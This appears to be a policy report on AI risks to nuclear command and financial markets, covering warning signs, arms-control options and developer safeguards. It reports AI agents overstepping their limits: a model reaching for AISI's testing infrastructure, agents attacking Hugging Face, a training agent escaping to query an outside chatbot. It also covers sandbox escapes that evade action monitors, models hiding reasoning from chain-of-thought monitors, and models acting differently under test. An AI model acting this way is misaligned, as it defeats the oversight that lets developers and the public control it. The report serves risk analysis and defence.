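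Two governments could promise to bar their military and intelligence services from hacking each other's nuclear command systems. Each could check for violations by searching its own networks for intruders. That makes a hacking ban easier to verify than most limits on software, although a government might miss a skilled intruder or blame the wrong country.

The countries would also have to agree on which networks the ban covers. A government that listed its nuclear networks would show attackers where to strike, but it could not expect other countries to avoid networks it kept secret. AI agents make this harder because they can go beyond their orders. Their operators could limit each agent to a short list of approved addresses, which would keep it out of nuclear networks without anyone having to identify those networks.

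Governments may not want to give up the option of hacking an enemy's nuclear command systems. In the war game run by Schneider and colleagues, most teams that had a cyber weapon their enemy lacked used it. A ban would probably appeal most to countries that fear being hacked as much as they hope to hack others.

### Crisis hotlines

If a government's AI agent attacked a rival without orders, the government would need to say so quickly and be believed. In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that officials would also begin a regular dialogue by November.

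A hotline would be more useful if it carried evidence as well as assurances. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese military network, for example, American officials could send the addresses of the agents' servers and the passwords the agents had stolen. Chinese technicians could use these to shut the agents out and check part of the American account. The officials would have to be willing to reveal this information and agree beforehand on who was allowed to send it.

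A crisis call also works only if the rival government answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Regular tests and an agreed duty officer on each side could make contact more routine, but either government could still refuse to talk.

The lines might also fail in a war. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, has proposed CATALINK, a communications system meant to keep working when others fail. Leaders would use simple devices to exchange short messages over several independent routes. They would need codes to prove who had sent each message, since AI can now imitate a president's voice. CATALINK could help two leaders who both wanted to avoid war, but it would not help much if one had already decided that the other was lying.

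### Giving leaders more time

If a missile warning is false, it becomes clear within about half an hour, when no warhead lands. A leader who doesn't plan to launch on warning can wait to find out. Waiting protects against faulty sensors, forged data and bad AI advice, even if nobody ever finds out what went wrong.

The Arms Control Association wants nuclear-armed states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation and to agree that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack. A government could remove launch on warning from its war plans, or store some warheads apart from their missiles so that preparing to fire took hours. But a country that gives up launch on warning needs enough hidden weapons to retaliate after an attack, and putting warheads back on missiles in a crisis could look like preparation for a first strike.

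Governments seem to be relying more on plans to launch nuclear weapons on warning of an attack. Su and colleagues report that states with such plans appear to be holding to them more firmly than before. American officials say China may be adopting one, and a retired Chinese missile officer said in 2020 that his country could retaliate before an enemy's weapons landed. Some analysts think India is building the same ability.

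### Can anyone verify limits on military AI?

Critics of arms control for AI make a strong practical argument that compliance would be hard to verify. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, which expired in February 2026, allowed inspectors to visit bases and count warheads. Inspectors can't check software in the same way, because a command centre could run an ordinary program during the visit and load an AI an hour later. Nor would any government let a rival study its launch software, since that would show the rival how to attack it.

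Some governments may also have a reason to break a promise of human control. Schwartz and Horowitz argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. A government that believed this might publicly make the promise while secretly building an automatic system. But a secret system could not frighten anyone, so the government would eventually have to reveal it, which would expose the broken promise.

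Perry World House says rapid technical change and the role of private companies make agreements harder, but considers these obstacles overstated. Armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement reached now would govern capabilities that will keep changing for years. Because companies develop much of the technology, some testing standards are already public, and negotiators could refer to them without revealing secrets.

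The argument about slow adoption is less convincing for software that a military can replace with an update. Negotiators could address this problem by limiting what any AI model may do. Public standards would help them write a clear rule, but wouldn't show whether a country was following it.

Some limits are worth adopting even if the other side cheats. If the United States keeps AI out of its launch orders, it protects itself from its own software's mistakes, whatever Russia does. Fail-safe reviews and independent sensors also help a country regardless of what its rival does. Verification matters much more for limits that could put a country at a disadvantage, such as a slower pace of conventional strikes or a ban on searching for hidden missiles. Governments could offer partial evidence of compliance, for example by inviting observers to a drill in which officers pass on a mock launch order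 by hand. The observers would see that a human procedure exists, though they could not rule out a hidden automatic one.

Others object that strict limits would give up uses of AI that could encourage restraint. The Federation of American Scientists notes that faster warning software might give leaders more time. AI could also compare thousands of satellite images to check whether a country was building more missile silos than a treaty allowed. A ban limited to named functions would preserve most of these benefits. But software that can find an undeclared missile launcher for a treaty inspector can also find it for an air force, and the country that owns the launcher cannot tell which of them is using the software.

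## What signs would give warning, and what can AI developers do?

A president has minutes to react to a missile warning, and an exchange may have only seconds to react to a market crash. Earlier signs could appear in an AI company's tests, a broker's records or a military planning office, but no single organisation can see all of them. The lead times below are rough estimates, because there are few real cases to measure.

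| Sign | Who could see it | Lead time | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model crosses a developer's danger threshold | The developer and outside testers | Weeks or months | Common, because developers err on the side of caution |
| An agent seeks access its task doesn't need | The developer, or the firm running the agent | Hours to weeks | Very common |
| A model behaves differently when tested | The developer and outside testers | Weeks or months | Fairly common |
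| Many accounts trade alike | Exchanges, regulators and brokers | Days to months | Very common |
| Order books thin at the same moment | Exchanges and trading firms | Seconds to hours | Very common |
| Many firms rely on a few models | AI providers, and regulators who ask | Months or years | Rarely false, but no guide to timing |
| Unexplained intrusions into NC3 | Network operators and intelligence services | Minutes to months | Common |
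| AI moves from analysis to recommendation | The government concerned | Months or years | Rarely false, but no guide to timing |
| People have less time for review | Commanders and inspectors | Months in drills, minutes in a crisis | Occasional |

### Signs in AI systems

AI companies set thresholds of dangerous ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* divides hacking ability into three tiers. A second-tier model can automate a whole attack on a reasonably hardened target, or find and exploit useful software flaws. A third-tier model can write working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal.

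Developers can see this sign early because they test models before release. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, so some of these warnings will be false. Tests can also miss a danger, because a model may be able to do more than any one test shows.

To reach the second tier for loss of control, a model must do long tasks about as well as a human expert and reliably evade detection, even by someone monitoring its written reasoning. Such a model might also hide these abilities from the testers. OpenAI calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory.

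An agent that seeks access it doesn't need is a more direct sign. AISI describes a model given a hacking test that a configuration mistake had made impossible. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. At OpenAI, a security alert drew attention to the agents' message board two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. That gave staff time to prevent the attack, but they did not see the alert as urgent.

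Such alerts are easy to dismiss because most are false. Suppose a bank's agents carry out 10,000 tasks a day, and one of them involves a real attempt to break in. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless tasks raises about 100 false alarms a day. If each takes ten minutes to check, staff spend almost 17 hours a day on them. The bank could make the monitor less sensitive, but then it would miss more real attempts. AISI adjusted its monitor for cheating several times to reduce false alarms, so it treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds.

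If a model suspects it is being tested, that alone is a weak sign of danger, because a well-behaved model may also notice that a scenario looks artificial. If the model also behaves differently when it suspects a test, the sign is much stronger, and the results of other tests become less reliable.

### Signs in markets

Exchanges and regulators can see that many accounts are trading alike, but they usually can't see why. Suppose 10,000 accounts each have a 1% chance of selling a certain share in a given hour. If they decide independently, about 100 will sell, and the number will rarely be below 70 or above 130. If 200 sell, something has made them act together, but it could be a shared AI model or bad news about the company.

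Brokers could help tell these apart, because they may know which model each customer's agent uses. A regulator could ask them for this information and compare how agents that use the same model trade on days without important news. If their trades still matched, the regulator would have found the weakness before a crash. But traders who follow the same index or strategy would also make similar trades and cause many false alarms.

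Thinning order books give far less warning. On the day of the 2010 flash crash, buyers had been growing scarce since the morning, but that often happens without a crash. By the time almost all the buy orders for E-mini futures had gone, the exchange's automatic pause was already starting, so an official watching the order book would have had no time to act.

Reliance on a few models is visible much earlier. AI providers know which financial firms are their customers, and regulators can ask firms which models they use. Counting suppliers may understate the danger, because Ross and colleagues found that models from different companies can make similar errors. Firms could depend on the same model for years without a crash, so this sign is more useful for setting limits on borrowing than for predicting when a crash will happen.

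### Signs in armed forces

The people who run a nuclear command network are the first who could notice an intruder. They may find the intruder months before an attack, or only when a system fails. Many alarms will not mean an attack is coming, because the intruder is only spying or the fault has an ordinary cause. Governments also have good reasons to keep intrusions secret, so a rival whose AI agent had strayed into the network might not learn of it in time to help.

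When a military moves AI from analyzing data to recommending actions, the change should be visible in its contracts, training manuals and software settings. For example, an image program that used to label vehicles might start to rank them as targets. The government can see this months ahead if someone is responsible for checking, such as in a fail-safe review. Outsiders mostly have to rely on vague public statements.

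Shrinking review time is a warning sign that is easier to measure. An officer who checks ten proposed targets an hour has six minutes for each, but only 36 seconds if AI raises the number to 100. Inspectors could record these times in drills and set a minimum. Better software may also make each target quicker to check, so a shorter review isn't always dangerous. Inspectors could test whether it is by adding deliberate errors to a drill and counting how many the officers catch.

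### Why AI models are becoming harder to read

Most advanced models can write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A second AI can read this text and raise an alarm if the model plans to do something harmful. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell what an AI is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. The primer lists financial services and critical national infrastructure among the settings where an agent's mistakes could do the most harm.

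AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

One reason is that models need to write down less of their reasoning. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives AISI's main figures. Without writing any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could only solve problems that would take the student up to about six minutes. Mathematics is only a stand-in for planning an attack, which involves many actions over a long time, but deciding to leave one report out of a president's briefing may take far less thought than the problems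 GPT-6 Astra solved.

Recent models were also better than older ones at leaving certain content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they still struggled when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and has no figures on how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

A monitor can also watch a model's actions, but this too is becoming less reliable. AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of the runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model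 with its safeguards switched off. Outside testers have also found weaknesses in the systems that developers use to monitor their own agents.

The loss of visible reasoning seems to be a side effect of ordinary progress in AI. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) reports an OpenAI study of how different stages of training affect our ability to monitor models through their written reasoning. Models that predict text better after their first stage of training can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text produced by other models can improve their control over what they write. The study describes its measures of these two abilities as imperfect, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

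AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. Banks and armed forces would therefore be unwise to rely on a model's written reasoning as their main warning. An alarm that sounds whenever an agent contacts an unapproved computer doesn't depend on knowing why the agent did it.

### Thresholds tied to action

A threshold is useful only if crossing it forces the developer to act. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not release a model with "High" ability in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The requirement for safeguards during development matters because the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never meant for release.

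In August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its upcoming model Astra might meet the Critical threshold for hacking. According to SecurityWeek, this assessment and the Hugging Face incident led OpenAI to pause reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. The delay was short, however. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) shows that customers were using Astra by 11 September, less than a month later.

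OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has reduced a risk enough. An internal safety group makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can reject, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes a stricter requirement that developers document their safety measures before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. The aim is a "safety case", a structured argument based on evidence, like those in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI admits that it can't yet make safety cases for AI as rigorous as the ones in those industries.

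Current thresholds also cover only part of the danger to markets and nuclear command. OpenAI's tiers measure whether a model can break into a bank's computers, but not whether thousands of copies would sell the same share at once. OpenAI has no such tiers for manipulating people and expects to deal with that risk mainly by monitoring models after release. A model could therefore stay below every hacking threshold and still start a crash or mislead a president.

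### Restricted access, sealed training and central halts

Developers can keep their strongest hacking models away from most attackers by checking who uses them. Anthropic does this with Mythos, and OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives vetted defenders access to stronger hacking abilities than the public gets. The restriction gives defenders time to repair flaws, but it works only if the right defenders have access. A small clearing house without access has to wait for others to find its flaws.

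In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring during research, because it doesn't think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), says that OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without an internet connection, behind several separate barriers. Teams of its strongest models keep trying to break out so that staff can find weak points first.

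The new measures followed a further escape on 20 September, when an agent in training got around the restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to check three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the work. It then paused training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added barriers.

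OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, using a central system called Control Room. The system cuts the model off at the servers that run it, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no off switch. The output also stops if Control Room fails. In September, most of the delay came before anyone gave the order, so OpenAI's monitors now stop the work automatically if a model reaches the internet.

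A trading program as fast as Knight Capital's would make more than 50,000 trades in 35 seconds, so a halt like this can't replace a broker's own limits. Stopping a model also doesn't cancel the orders it has already sent to an exchange. If many funds used the same model to manage risk, switching it off during a crash could leave them all without risk software, so they would need a simpler backup that they had already tested.

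Isolating a model protects the outside world only during research. When OpenAI's staff start using a model for their own work, it can reach the internet and the company's messages and source code. A bank that later buys access may also give the model passwords and permission to trade. From then on, safety depends much more on how the model behaves and on the bank's controls.

### Delaying training or release

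A developer can also delay work on a model until its safeguards are ready. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. No security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic has also paused the launch of new models, and it will wait 14 days before using each new leading model to improve later ones.

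*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues for these steps on the grounds that developers' choices largely determine how dangerous AI is. Amodei wants laws that require risk assessments, outside testing and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. He also wants independent evaluators to work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. Outsiders could then see some of the earliest warning signs, which only the developer may see now.

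Critics think much longer delays are necessary. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, probably with China's agreement. Forecasters in Lifland's group estimated that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous abilities by a median of two to three days. A short delay could still be worthwhile if it stops someone from stealing the model, but it gives banks and armed forces almost no extra time to prepare.

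### What developers must report

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. These include serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, sets deadlines for the first report, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved. The deadline is two days for such a disruption, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

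A payment system that failed for three days and then recovered might not count as an irreversible disruption, although it could count under another heading. The act also exempts AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not require anyone to report a faulty AI in a nuclear command system.

As passed in 2025, California's SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A purely financial crash would not trigger the shorter deadline. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.

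California's AI safety law did not cover the Hugging Face attack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Three of the law's four kinds of reportable incident require physical injury, death or other harm from a catastrophic risk, and the attack caused none of these. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

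OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the attack (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). New York and Illinois have also passed laws on advanced AI that include incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

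OpenAI has gone further voluntarily. It investigates failures of its safeguards even if they did no harm, and any employee can propose making an incident public. If staff disagree, the company's own safety group decides, so outsiders still depend on OpenAI's judgment.

### What developers can't control

None of these measures can stop people from misusing an open-weight model they have already downloaded, because they can remove its safeguards and ignore any order to halt it. AISI's tests suggest that restricting a new model may give defenders only about half a year before open-weight models catch up at hacking. The delay helps only if defenders use it to repair their systems, and repairs already lag far behind the discovery of flaws.

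Competition limits how long any company will pause. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese models by more than 6 to 12 months. A company that paused alone for a year could lose its lead without making the world's most capable model any safer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the idea of coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals at a staff meeting, but Siddiqui reports that agreement may be difficult.

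Amodei argues that competition can also improve safety, because people choose to work for responsible companies and rivals then copy their practices. His evidence is mostly his own experience of hiring. OpenAI's change of mind about SB 53 suggests that a serious incident can persuade companies at least as well as competition does.

Reports also arrive too late to stop a fast crisis. In 2010, E-mini prices collapsed and nearly recovered within 36 minutes of the start of Waddell & Reed's order. The EU code's shortest reporting deadline is two days. A report can only help prevent the next crisis, unless developers must also report warning signs before anyone is harmed.

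Even then, the deadline would matter. If California's 15-day deadline had applied to OpenAI's security alert of 27 June, the report would have been due on 12 July, a day after the agents began running commands on Hugging Face's servers. A five-day deadline would have made it due on 2 July, and outsiders could have asked OpenAI to stop the tests before the attack began.
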